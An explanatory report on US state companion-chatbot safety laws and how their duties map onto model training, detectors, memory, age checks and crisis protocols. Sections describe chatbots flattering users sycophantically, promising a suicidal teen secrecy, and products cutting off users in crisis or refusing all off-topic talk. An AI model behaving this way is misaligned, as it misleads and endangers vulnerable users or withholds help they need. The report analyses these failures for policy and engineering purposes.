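# How chatbot safety statutes shape model training and product safety engineering

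## Chatbot safety statutes and the parts of a chatbot they reach

Conduct statutes regulate what a chatbot says or does in conversation, rather than how a company handles data or who may use the product. In the United States, they are state laws. New York passed the first in May 2025, and twelve states now have at least one. Most apply to companion chatbots, which are AI systems that give human-like replies and can sustain a relationship with a user.

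The duties fall on the operator, the person or company that makes the chatbot available to users. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, note that the operator is responsible for compliance even if another company built the underlying model. They also found that the statutes commonly give every user some protections, typically a disclosure that the chatbot is an AI and a response to talk of self-harm, and give minors additional ones, such as limits on sexual content and on manipulation.

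Millions of people treat companion chatbots as friends, and the language models behind these products learn intimate details about their users, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), an analysis of the bill that became California's first chatbot safety law. *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025), by the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection and AI governance, links the surge in chatbot bills to Senate hearings and to investigations by Congress and the Federal Trade Commission.

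### The laws in order of date

- May 2025, New York. Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) describes this as the first state law to require safeguards for AI companions, with a start date of November 5, 2025. The text, in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), obliges operators to keep a crisis protocol: a procedure for detecting expressions of suicidal thought or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. Operators must also tell users, at the start and at least every three hours, that they are not communicating with a human.
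- October 2025, California. SB 243, in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), has a similar crisis protocol and adds duties toward users whom the operator knows to be minors, among them a reminder every three hours to take a break. Its core duties began on January 1, 2026, and annual reports to the state begin on July 1, 2027, as Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025) sets out.
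- First half of 2026, nine more states. The governors of Oregon and Idaho signed bills within the same week, as Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reported in early April, and Nebraska followed in the middle of that month. Washington's HB 2225 and Oregon's SB 1546 start on January 1, 2027, and the Idaho and Nebraska laws on July 1, 2027, according to a list from WashU Law, the law school of Washington University in St. Louis. Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026) dates Connecticut's SB 5 to May 27; its chatbot rules start on January 1, 2027. Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island also passed laws that start in 2027.
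- Summer 2026, Hawaii. SB 3001 was in force by September.
- September 10, 2026, California again. SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", adds risk assessments, parental controls, default limits on use and independent audits for chatbots that children use. Most of the duties start on July 1, 2027, as the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) provides.
- October 28, 2026, New York again. S9051B, in the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that operators may not provide to minors. It starts on January 1, 2027.

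Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026) counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws as of September 1. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine states' laws were due to take effect in 2027. The two laws signed since then are in states already counted, so the total is still twelve in early December 2026. Other counts differ slightly. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives twelve as of June, before Hawaii's governor had signed, but names only eleven.

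A looser definition would add more states. Maine has had a chatbot disclosure law since 2025. Under a New Hampshire law in effect since January 2026, providers may be liable for chatbots that knowingly encourage a child toward harm. At least eight states have laws that cover only mental health chatbots. More may follow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills across 37 states for the year.

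California's SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors and sets no separate date for the deletion. California bills normally take effect on the January 1 after signing, but most of the replacement duties do not start until July. On a plain reading, the old requirement to give minors break reminders ends six months before the new session limits begin. The crisis protocol stays in force throughout.

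The word "companion" is misleading because these laws may also cover general-purpose assistants. SB 243's test is whether a system can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and a general assistant with a memory can arguably do both. Tobey and colleagues read the laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska as going further and covering bots that simulate human conversation, though law firms' descriptions of Connecticut's definition differ. New York's 2025 law was narrower. It covered only systems designed to do three things: remember past sessions, ask unprompted emotional questions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. New York's 2026 law drops that test and covers any generative system with a natural-language interface that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, except tools confined to a purpose such as customer service.

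The subject matter has also shifted. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, described states as moving past disclosures and crisis protocols to the design and operation of chatbots. What an engineer has to do about a rule depends heavily on which part of the design it covers.

### The chatbot as a stack

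A chatbot product is built on a pretrained model, a neural network that has learned from an enormous body of writing to predict the next piece of text. It can continue a conversation in almost any voice, kind or cruel. In post-training, the developer trains the model further until it behaves like an assistant, using example replies, human or AI feedback, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. Both steps change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and both take time and money to redo.

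The parts of a chatbot outside the model's weights are easier to change than the weights. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before the conversation to steer the model without changing its weights. It often sets the persona, the character that the chatbot presents, which may be a plain assistant or an invented friend with a name and a history. Detectors, also called classifiers, are separate models that score a message or conversation for a category such as suicide risk. An input detector checks what the user writes, and an output detector checks the reply before the user sees it. Memory carries material from earlier conversations into later ones. The interface includes the buttons, timers, notices and notifications. The account holds what the operator knows about the user, including any evidence of age. Age assurance covers methods of establishing or estimating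 whether a user is a minor.

One company may own the whole stack, but often a small operator rents a model from a large developer and controls only the upper layers. The statutes make that operator responsible for replies that depend a good deal on another firm's post-training.

### One message, layer by layer

Suppose a 15-year-old has been talking to a chatbot for two and a half hours on a school night. She writes that nobody would notice if she were gone, that only the chatbot understands her, and that it must not tell anyone.

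The age on the account affects which rules apply. She gave a false birth year when she signed up, so the operator lists her as 21. SB 243's duties toward minors depend on the operator knowing that a user is a minor, and this operator doesn't know. SB 1119 will close much of this gap by requiring operators either to determine users' ages, mainly from signals supplied by the phone's operating system or app store, or to give every user the child protections. Under the interim standard in New York's new law, which applies until state rules replace it, operators can rely on a self-declared age only when the user claims to be a minor.

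SB 1119's default settings include a timer in the interface that stops a child's session after one hour and her use for the day after two hours. Only a parent can change these settings. Under those defaults, she could not have sent this message at this point. Being cut off may have got her to bed, but it may also have left her alone with the thought.

If she spent last week describing how her friends had dropped her, remembering that could help the chatbot see that tonight's message is more alarming, but it could also help the chatbot pose as her one loyal friend. SB 1119 turns off memory across conversations by default but exempts information necessary for the child's safety. When the user is a minor, the New York law bars the use of personal or health information from any earlier session, and that clause has no such exemption.

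Next the input detector scores the message. She has not used the word "suicide", so a keyword list would miss her, and the operator needs a trained classifier that scores the phrasing. If the classifier returns 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the operator has set the alarm threshold at 0.5, the message triggers no alarm. A lower threshold would catch her message, but it would also flag some people who are only quoting song lyrics. All twelve states require a crisis protocol, and every such protocol depends on a decision like this about which messages trigger it.

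The model now receives her message together with the conversation so far and the system prompt. If the prompt sets up a devoted friend who is always there, the chatbot is most likely to reply in that role, perhaps promising to keep the secret and assuring her that it understands her as nobody else does. Post-training might lead it to respond better, such as by taking her seriously, asking directly whether she is thinking of suicide and urging her to talk to an adult she trusts. The newest laws regulate what the chatbot says at this point. SB 1119 requires reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from claiming a special understanding of a child or encouraging reliance on it for emotional support, while New York bans outputs that encourage secrecy.

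An output detector can still block a bad reply and replace it with a safer one. The interface can then show a crisis line and a button to call it. If the operator determines that a threat is credible and imminent, SB 1119 requires it either to notify a parent whose account is linked to the user's, provided that this would not put the user in serious danger, or to give the user a direct route to a crisis helpline.

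Rules on timers and notices are easy to implement and check. Rules that depend on a detector or on the model's own replies are harder, because both will always make some errors. None of the four California and New York texts prescribes a training method. They affect the model's weights only indirectly, through rules on outputs, SB 1119's risk assessment before release and its limits on reusing children's personal information, and a New York remedy that allows a court to order the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. An operator facing a ban on some kind of reply can therefore filter the output of an unchanged model, or retrain the model (or ask its supplier to). A filter leaves in place the model's tendency to produce the banned replies. Retraining may remove that tendency, but it may also change behavior the law doesn't cover.

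### Alignment, honesty and sycophancy

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want from it, including in situations its training did not cover. One part of alignment is honesty, which means that a model asserts only what it has grounds to believe, with fitting confidence, and does not create false impressions. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Dishonesty and sycophancy overlap but are not the same. A chatbot that tells the girl it lies awake worrying about her is being dishonest, whether or not it flatters her. It is being sycophantic if it agrees that her friends never cared when its only evidence is her account of a bad week.

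In a common form of post-training, people choose the reply they prefer from each pair. A separate reward model learns to give each reply a score r, so that the chance of a person preferring reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))). The developer then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty of strength β for diverging from the original model. At the mathematical optimum, the new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β).

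Suppose the starting model gives two replies equally often, the replies differ only in that one agrees with the user, and people pick the agreeing reply 60 percent of the time. The gap in score is only ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, but with β at 0.1, the optimally trained chatbot gives the agreeing reply about 58 times as often as the other. Real training stops short of the optimum and mixes in other signals, so the figure is only an illustration, but a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in a model. Users' approval in the middle of a conversation may be a worse guide still, since it reflects how a reply felt at that moment. For example, a distressed teenager may well give her best ratings to the replies that keep her from telling anyone.

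Both of the newest laws address this tendency by name. New York's S9051B bans outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy" with a minor but defines neither term. SB 1119 requires reasonable measures against praise or flattery out of proportion to the context. Gluck said it was unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). An engineer writing a training target would have to decide where that boundary lies.

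There are several kinds of evidence on how such duties work in practice, each with a main weakness. Statutory texts set out an operator's duties but do not show how a product behaves. Company documents describe safeguards from the inside, but the company chooses what to publish. Court records can include what it left unpublished, though the parties select that material to support their case. Detector tests measure error rates on labeled messages, which may differ greatly from real traffic, where users at risk are rare. Simulated conversations can run much longer than a human tester would continue, but a script or another language model replaces the person. Tests of products on the market examine what people actually use, but the operator may soon replace the tested version. Experiments with people give the most direct evidence of how users react, though researchers cannot ethically leave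 anyone in a real crisis without help. Training experiments can isolate cause and effect inside a model, usually a smaller one than the products use. Audits and usage statistics could eventually cover those products at full scale, but California's annual counts of crisis referrals do not begin until July 2027, and the first audits under SB 1119 are not due until January 2029.

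## What the statutory texts require developers to build

Before writing any code, an engineer implementing these laws has to determine whether they cover the product and which users count as minors. Five texts are detailed enough to build from: California's SB 243 and SB 1119 (Adam's Law), whose final wording the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters (2026) reproduces; New York's S9051B; the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026); and the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026).

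### Which chatbots and which users

In Washington and California, coverage depends on what a chatbot can do. Washington's law applies to any AI system with a natural-language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. California's law covers such systems only if they can also meet a user's social needs. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* points out that even a tutor or a coaching app can meet such a test. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) read California's definition as covering such products only if they can recall a user's past interactions. Under that reading, an operator could strengthen its argument that the law doesn't cover its assistant by designing it to retain nothing between conversations.

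Oregon's test is narrower and nearly the same as the three-part test New York used in 2025. A system must meet every part, including the one about asking unprompted questions on emotional topics, so an assistant that never brings up feelings on its own arguably falls outside Oregon's test, though it falls within S9051B.

None of the five laws exempts general assistants as a class. The exemptions cover products with a narrow purpose, and they differ in how narrow it must be. Suppose a 17-year-old learning to program tells a coding assistant built on a general model that his parents are divorcing, and it replies kindly. Oregon exempts software that operates solely for technical assistance, however fluently it converses. California exempts a bot "used only for" such work, and it is unclear whether one kind reply would disqualify it. Washington, on the likelier reading, withdraws the exemption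 if the bot both sustains a relationship and tends to stir emotions. S9051B, in the text from the New York State Senate, exempts a technical assistant only if it is "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose", so this assistant would not qualify. Its operator would have to add a filter that refuses every other topic, but a bot unable to respond to anything else also couldn't give a suicidal student a hotline number.

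Several laws also exempt video game characters that cannot discuss subjects such as mental health, as well as some voice-activated speakers. Washington leaves out curriculum tools that do not offer open-ended companionship, and Oregon leaves out software that operates solely for education, financial services or patient care. Adam's Law excludes chatbots that a college offers only for educational use or an employer offers only to its own staff. According to Tobey and colleagues, Hawaii's law is the only one of the twelve states' laws without exceptions for business or other narrow uses.

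The laws also differ on when an operator must treat someone as a minor. SB 243's duties toward minors apply only when the operator has actual knowledge that the user is a minor. Washington's law also covers products directed to minors, and Oregon's also covers users whom the operator "has reason to believe" are minors, which may require the operator to act on hints such as mentions of homework.

Adam's Law and S9051B instead put the burden on establishing that a user is not a minor. In New York, an operator may not give any user the features that the law calls unsafe unless it has used a permitted method to establish this. An adult who has skipped the age check therefore gets the same restricted chatbot as a teenager. If a California operator gives everyone the child protections instead of determining ages, an adult keeps the child's time limits until the operator actually knows that the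 user is not a child. For apps, Eichen and Leong explain, the age signal will place the user in one of four brackets (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult). For browsers, the state's proposed rules would allow facial age estimation, identity documents or cryptographic proof of age, but not a user's own statement of their age.

### Duties and components

The table lists the main duties and the part of the product where an engineer would implement each one. In the rows for Adam's Law and S9051B, "children" includes adults who get the child version by default.

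| Duty | Law and users protected | Part of the product | What the operator must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect suicidal talk and refer the user to a crisis service | SB 243, Oregon, Washington and New York's 2025 law; all users | Input detector, referral notice | Alarm threshold |
| Intervene further if the talk continues | Oregon; all users | Conversation tracking, model's replies | What the further step is |
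| Detect eating disorders | Washington; all users | Input detector | Where dieting ends |
| Act on a credible and imminent threat | Adam's Law; children | Second threshold or human review, parent link, call button | Who judges the threat, and how |
| Give notice of AI at the start and every three hours | New York's 2025 law and Washington; all users | Interface timer | How long a pause resets the clock |
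| Give notice every hour | Washington; minors | Timer tied to account age | The same |
| Prevent claims to be human | Washington, all users; Oregon, Adam's Law and S9051B, minors | Persona, system prompt, post-training, output detector | How to treat role-play |
| Restrict memory | Adam's Law and S9051B; children | Memory store and retrieval filter | Which facts are too personal or risky |
| Limit sessions to one hour and days to two | Adam's Law; children | Counter across the operator's chatbots | What counts as time spent chatting |
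| Turn off push notifications | Adam's Law; children | Notification settings | Little |
| Prevent romance, guilt, secrecy and similar conduct | Oregon, Washington, Adam's Law and S9051B; minors | Persona, system prompt, post-training, output detector | Where warmth becomes a violation |

### Crisis protocols

SB 243 prohibits operators from letting a chatbot engage with users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a hotline or text line if they express suicidal thoughts, and operators must publish the protocol's details. Engineers therefore need to control what the model writes and detect suicidal thoughts in what users write. The text on LegiScan sets no accuracy target for either. New York's older law is similar and requires "reasonable efforts" at detection (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions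 and requirements*, 2025).

SB 243 also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". The clause appears in the section on annual reports to the state, so an operator could argue that it covers only how to count cases. Gluck, in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, places it under the safety protocol instead. The difference may not matter much, because the referrals an operator has to count come from the same detector that the protocol relies on. The statute also doesn't define the phrase, which is a bigger problem. A clinician-checked classifier might qualify, and so might a screening questionnaire that the chatbot gives the user.

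SB 243's reporting section also requires operators to describe their protocols "to prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions with the user". Read literally, this describes a chatbot that shows a hotline number and then refuses to discuss the subject, because even asking someone directly about suicidal thoughts in order to help is a response about suicidal ideation. The main duty in SB 243 concerns harmful content and doesn't require silence, so an operator has room to build a chatbot that responds more helpfully than the literal reading would allow.

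Oregon's law requires operators to use evidence-based methods to detect suicidal or self-harm ideation or intent, and the chatbot must supply a link and contact details for 988, the national crisis line. If the operator identifies the user as under 25, the chatbot may offer a youth peer-support line instead. If the user continues to express such thoughts after the referral, the chatbot must provide "additional intervention", which the operator must design using clinical best practices and expertise.

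To comply, the software has to remember that it has already made a referral. Suppose a man of 23 writes that he wants to die, gets the link, and ten minutes later writes that he called and nobody picked up. His second message contains no suicidal words, so a detector that scores messages one at a time would probably miss it. The operator needs a detector that scores the whole conversation, and a second response that does more than repeat the link. Oregon's law doesn't define that response. The Future of Privacy Forum contrasts the law with a failed Virginia bill that would have required reasonable efforts to notify emergency services or the police in some high-risk cases. Oregon doesn't require this, but an operator can't be sure that a longer supportive reply is enough. Tobey and colleagues found that Colorado and Georgia also require escalation for repeated or severe signs.

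Washington's statute extends the protocol to eating disorders and requires operators to take reasonable measures against content that describes how to self-harm, even if the content doesn't encourage it. Someone following a doctor's advice and an underweight teenager could ask for a low-calorie meal plan in the same words. The Future of Privacy Forum expects these cases to be hard to distinguish and warns that operators may restrict harmless nutrition advice. A detector tuned for suicide won't help much with these requests, so developers will probably need a separate category with its own training examples.

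For children, Adam's Law adds a higher alert level, a credible and imminent threat, which calls for more than a referral. If the operator responds by notifying a linked parent, it must also tell the child it is doing so, and it must have warned children with linked accounts that this could happen. Under a broader June draft, operators would have notified parents by default within 12 hours when an account showed a substantial risk of any harm the bill covered, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

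The final law leaves operators to decide what is credible and imminent and doesn't say how. An operator could set a second, higher threshold on its detector, send the highest-scoring conversations to human reviewers, or both. Judging credibility takes care, but an imminent risk needs a quick response, so a reviewer who takes an hour may be too late. The call button is much easier to build than the other response because it needs no parent account and no judgment about whether the child's home is safe, so many operators may rely on it alone.

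### Notices and the gap in California

New York's 2025 law has the simplest disclosure rule, requiring a notice to every user at the start and every three hours. Under the text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), the opening notice need not appear more than once a day. Washington requires a notice every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. California and Oregon require a notice to users in general only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. A plainly labeled assistant might never need one, but a companion with a human name and photograph probably would. Both states also require a reminder every three hours for minors that includes advice to take a break.

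Engineers have to decide when to reset the reminder timer. California's reminder applies to "continuing" interactions, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the law doesn't specify whether a short pause ends one. If a 20-minute dinner break resets the timer, a teenager could chat for two hours and fifty minutes before dinner and just as long afterward without seeing a reminder. A cautious operator would count total time and reset the timer only after a long absence. Some operators may use Washington's one-hour interval for minors for all users, since it is the shortest.

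Of these five laws, only Washington's also bars chatbots from claiming to be human when the user is an adult. Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent such claims, including when someone asks, and to keep the chatbot from generating anything that conflicts with the notice. For example, a companion that introduces itself as a 26-year-old nurse from Tacoma would contradict the notice. Fixing this means changing the persona and probably testing whether the model stays truthful when a user pleads with it to say it's a real person.

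The wording of Adam's Law confirms the six-month gap in California's break reminders. The law rewrites section 22602 of the state's code, where SB 243 put the reminder, and sets no delayed effective date for the rewritten section. Another bill would have kept the old duties toward minors in amended form, but it went to the legislature's inactive file on August 30, according to CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026).

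SB 243's automatic AI notice to known minors and its measures against sexual content also lapse for those six months, though the notice for users who might be misled remains. The duty to determine ages has no delayed date, so from January operators will have to identify which users are children or give everyone protections that are not yet in force. This looks like a drafting error. Operators have run the reminders since January 2026 and would gain little by removing them for half a year.

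### Memory and time

Adam's Law requires operators to turn off memory across conversations for children by default. It exempts safety information, information used to identify the user, and preferences such as school settings. The rule limits what the model can draw on, not what the company stores. The June draft would have limited both with an "ephemeral mode" that deleted conversations within 48 hours. Under the final law, once an operator has notified a parent of an imminent threat, it must instead keep any record that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of self-harm for at least three years.

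For users aged 16 and 17, the rule is looser and harder to implement. They may reopen stored conversations, provided that the operator doesn't use those conversations to build lasting profiles. The operator may also provide memory by default if it has effective guardrails against the "degradation" of its child safety measures. The concern is that a chatbot may behave less safely as material from a relationship accumulates. A language model bases each reply on all the text in its input, including the operator's instructions. A 1,000-word set of instructions makes up half of a 2,000-word input but only 2 percent of a 50,000-word one. That share alone doesn't determine how the model behaves, but long stretches of earlier conversation can pull its replies toward the same tone and assumptions. Memory can bring that material into a new conversation from the first message.

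Adam's Law suggests two kinds of guardrail. The first keeps memory from reinforcing, recalling or extending earlier exchanges on topics that the operator has identified as high-risk. If a 16-year-old girl has talked about both her chemistry exam and skipping meals, the chatbot could remember the exam but should not open the next conversation by praising her for not eating. An engineer would need to label each memory by topic and use the labels to filter memories before they reach the model. The safety exemption should still allow the operator to keep a warning about the skipped meals for the detector, so that it gives her next message a higher risk score. The second kind of guardrail is "research-backed technical controls", such as limits on the number of turns in a conversation.

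New York's bar on personal information from earlier sessions would forbid that warning. S9051B also treats a chatbot's use of personal information as unsafe if the chatbot acquired it from the user more than twelve hours earlier. Since the bar already covers earlier sessions, the twelve-hour limit matters only within a session. It would mainly affect companion apps that present the whole relationship as one continuous conversation, where a user may never clearly start a new session. These apps would have to timestamp every personal detail and remove it from the model's input after twelve hours, while keeping the rest of the conversation readable. Starting a new session each day would probably be simpler. A national operator could run separate memory systems for New York and California or apply New York's stricter rule everywhere, which would mean giving up the safety warning in California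 too.

The time limits are simpler. The two-hour daily total covers all the companion chatbots the operator controls, so developers have to count time per account rather than per character or app. Nobody can change these defaults without a linked parent account. If they applied to a general assistant, a 17-year-old would get two hours a day for everything, including homework. Push notifications are off entirely, whereas the June draft would have stopped them only at certain hours.

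### Personas and conduct

The longest lists in these laws concern what the chatbot may say to a minor. Adam's Law names fourteen kinds of conduct that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent. Some involve harmful content, such as sexual material and encouragement of self-harm, drug use or disordered eating. Others involve the chatbot's relationship with the child. The chatbot should not express romantic interest, claim to be conscious or capable of emotion, discourage breaks, or present purchases as necessary to keep the friendship going. It also should not talk a child out of taking a health worry to an adult or help the child get around parental controls. It may not attempt to diagnose or treat the child unless it is a regulated medical device.

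Washington and Oregon have shorter lists that overlap with this one. Both target chatbots that act lonely or abandoned when a minor wants to leave. Oregon's list also covers rewards or affirmations meant to prolong use, whether or not they follow a variable schedule, and material misrepresentations about the chatbot's identity, capabilities or training data. The training data requirement is unusual because a language model may have no reliable information about its own training. An operator could put accurate facts in the system prompt and train the model to admit when it doesn't know.

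New York's twelve unsafe features restrict more of ordinary conversation. They include outputs suggesting that the chatbot is a "real or fictional" human character, which would seem to stop it from playing Juliet in an interview for a student's English assignment. The chatbot may not imply a personal or professional relationship with a minor, so even "as your tutor" is risky. It also may not ask unsolicited questions about emotions that go beyond a direct response to the user. It could probably still ask the 15-year-old who wrote that nobody would notice if she were gone whether she was thinking of suicide, because the question answers her message. Asking the next morning how she was feeling would be much harder to defend, because the question would be unprompted and rely on the previous session. The list also covers flattery, personal opinions, encouragement of secrecy, and engagement that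 overrides safety guardrails. The attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship.

Conduct like this is hard to recognize by its wording, as the rules about secrecy show. Washington's list includes encouraging minors to withhold information from parents or other trusted adults. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that this is difficult to apply in families with conflict or abuse. If a girl says that her father hits her and asks whether she must tell him about her talk with a school counselor, the safest answer may be no. Adam's Law expressly protects age-appropriate information about abuse and neglect, but Washington's law has no such exception. An output detector trained to block every suggestion of secrecy would block that answer, so its input should include the conversation as well as the reply.

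The quickest way to follow these rules is to change the system prompt, but its effect may weaken over a long conversation. An output detector slows responses and makes errors of its own. Short deadlines still make these fixes more practical than retraining. LaCasse noted the short lead time for New York's law, about nine weeks from signature to effective date.

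## Company documents and court records on crisis response

The largest chatbot developers had built much of a crisis protocol before any statute required one. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published the most about how its protocol works, and lawsuits have made some of its internal records public. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has also described its protocol publicly, and operators have begun to post the protocols that SB 243 requires.

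### Teaching the model how to reply

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a process that starts with written guides, which define kinds of sensitive conversation and the behavior the company wants in each. Staff map the possible harms, start to measure them, and ask outside experts to review the definitions. They then retrain the model, adjust the product and measure again. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed in 2025. Some wrote ideal replies to difficult messages, which a developer can use as training examples, and others rated replies from different models.

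OpenAI has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions, acknowledge the user's feelings and point to help, according to its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). With GPT-5, released in August 2025, the company added a training method called safe completions, which teaches the model to help as far as it safely can. A nursing student who asks about overdoses might get an explanation of symptoms and treatment but no quantities.

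Anthropic said in December 2025 that it uses reinforcement learning for the same purpose. The rewards are based on people's feedback about how Claude should act and on data Anthropic generated from its own idea of Claude's character. On Claude.ai, its consumer product, a system prompt adds guidance on sensitive conversations. Operators that pay to use the model in their own products get the trained model without that prompt.

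### Detecting risk in a message or a history

A good reply to a user at risk doesn't alert anyone else, so these products also run detectors. Anthropic's is a small model that scans active conversations. According to Anthropic's published protocol, it flags possible suicidal thoughts, as well as fiction about suicide and requests for advice on helping someone else. A novelist working on a suicide scene will therefore sometimes see a crisis banner. This does little harm when the detector only triggers a banner, but such a broad detector would be hard to justify if it triggered a call to a parent.

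OpenAI also runs classifiers on the model's output and blocks replies that go against its safety training, with stronger protections for minors and logged-out users. In August 2025 it admitted that some replies that should have been blocked had got through, usually because the classifier rated the content as less serious than it was, and said it was adjusting the thresholds.

Risk that builds up across conversations is harder to catch. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) point out in *AI and Suicide Prevention* that past self-harm and suicide attempts are the strongest predictors of suicide, and that most AI systems have no access to that history. They wrote this primer for a workshop held by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include AI companies and civil society groups.

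*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a separate model that writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. For example, a man might mention on Monday that he has been giving away his belongings, then open a new chat on Thursday and ask for the maximum dose of a painkiller. Without a note about Monday's chat, Thursday's question would look ordinary.

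The company reported that its updates improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm tests by 50 percent within long conversations and by 39 percent across several conversations, but it gave no starting rates. A 50 percent improvement could be a rise from 40 to 60 percent or from 60 to 90 percent, so the figures don't show how often responses were still unsafe. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors, and an error could lead the model to treat a harmless question as a warning sign.

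New York's limits on minors' information from earlier sessions will probably rule out such notes. *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026) defended memory for teenagers partly by arguing that it helps the system recognize concerning patterns. O'Leary is an OpenAI executive and the company has a commercial interest in memory, but this argument seems right.

### Switching models, showing a banner, stopping the chat

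When a detector flags a conversation, the operator can have a different model reply. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Reasoning models spend longer working through the context before they answer, and in OpenAI's tests they followed safety guidelines more consistently. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, added in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system routes each message separately and that the switch between models is temporary.

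The model or the interface can provide the crisis referral. In August 2025, OpenAI said its model was trained to refer users to hotlines. Claude.ai adds a banner, triggered by a classifier, with contacts from ThroughLine, a company that maintains a helpline network in more than 170 countries. Using both is safer because the banner can still appear when the model's reply omits the referral, and the model can still give a number when the classifier misses the message. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found in tests that Claude showed crisis resources and maintained its position when testers pushed back.

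Google added a redesigned "Help is available" panel and a one-touch connection to a crisis hotline to its chatbot Gemini in April 2026, according to the company's *An update on our mental health work*. The connection stays on screen for the rest of the conversation, according to Tech Brew's *Google Gemini beefs up mental health support* (2026). This is sensible, because a number given only once soon scrolls out of sight.

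Companies disagree about whether the chatbot should then keep talking. Saltz and Leibowicz found that, as of February 2026, Google redirected users to crisis resources without continuing the conversation if a prompt scored high for self-harm. In September 2025, Meta began blocking its chatbots from discussing suicide or self-harm with teenagers and directing the teenagers to expert resources instead, according to Value the Markets' *OpenAI and Meta say they're fixing AI chatbots*. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to stay in the conversation and encourage the user to seek help.

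A chatbot that stops talking to someone in crisis can't say anything harmful to them, but Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting the person off may itself be harmful because it abandons them. They also describe a method that crisis hotlines use, in which a trained layperson asks directly about suicide, persuades the person to accept help and refers them to it. A chatbot that stops at the first sign of crisis can only make the referral. It is probably better for the chatbot to firmly refuse to give dangerous information and keep talking about everything else. However, this depends on the model doing both for hours, and companies concede that their models' safety training can weaken in long chats.

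### Human review and alerts

ChatGPT can also alert someone the user knows. Parents with a linked account have been able to receive alerts since the fall of 2025, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) extends the idea to adults:

1. The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation first.
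3. A small team of trained reviewers reads the case. OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a brief message explaining that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in. The message includes no chat details.

This feature is similar to the parental notice in Adam's Law. Even a one-hour review delays help in an emergency, so the crisis line still has to be on screen during the review. The feature does nothing for adults who never nominated anyone, and these adults may include many of the most isolated users.

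OpenAI's reviewers may refer a case to the police if a user poses an imminent threat to other people. In August 2025, the company said it did not refer self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed self-harm cases to the police or connected users directly to human support. People who had been suicidal told them that a forced rescue can go badly, particularly for minorities who face a higher risk of police violence. Some people avoid helplines because they fear involuntary hospitalization.

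### How common these conversations are

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users that month, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, so the estimate comes to about 1.2 million people a week. The share of messages with such signs, explicit or implicit, was 0.05 percent. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.15 percent showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users fall into more than one of these groups.

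OpenAI warned that small differences in method can change these numbers a lot. If a detector wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those errors would make up a third of the 0.15 percent. The detector would also miss people who hide their intentions. The figure is good enough to show that a large operator will encounter suicidal users every minute of the day, but not to compare companies that use different detectors. California's annual referral counts will have the same problem.

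### The companies' own test results

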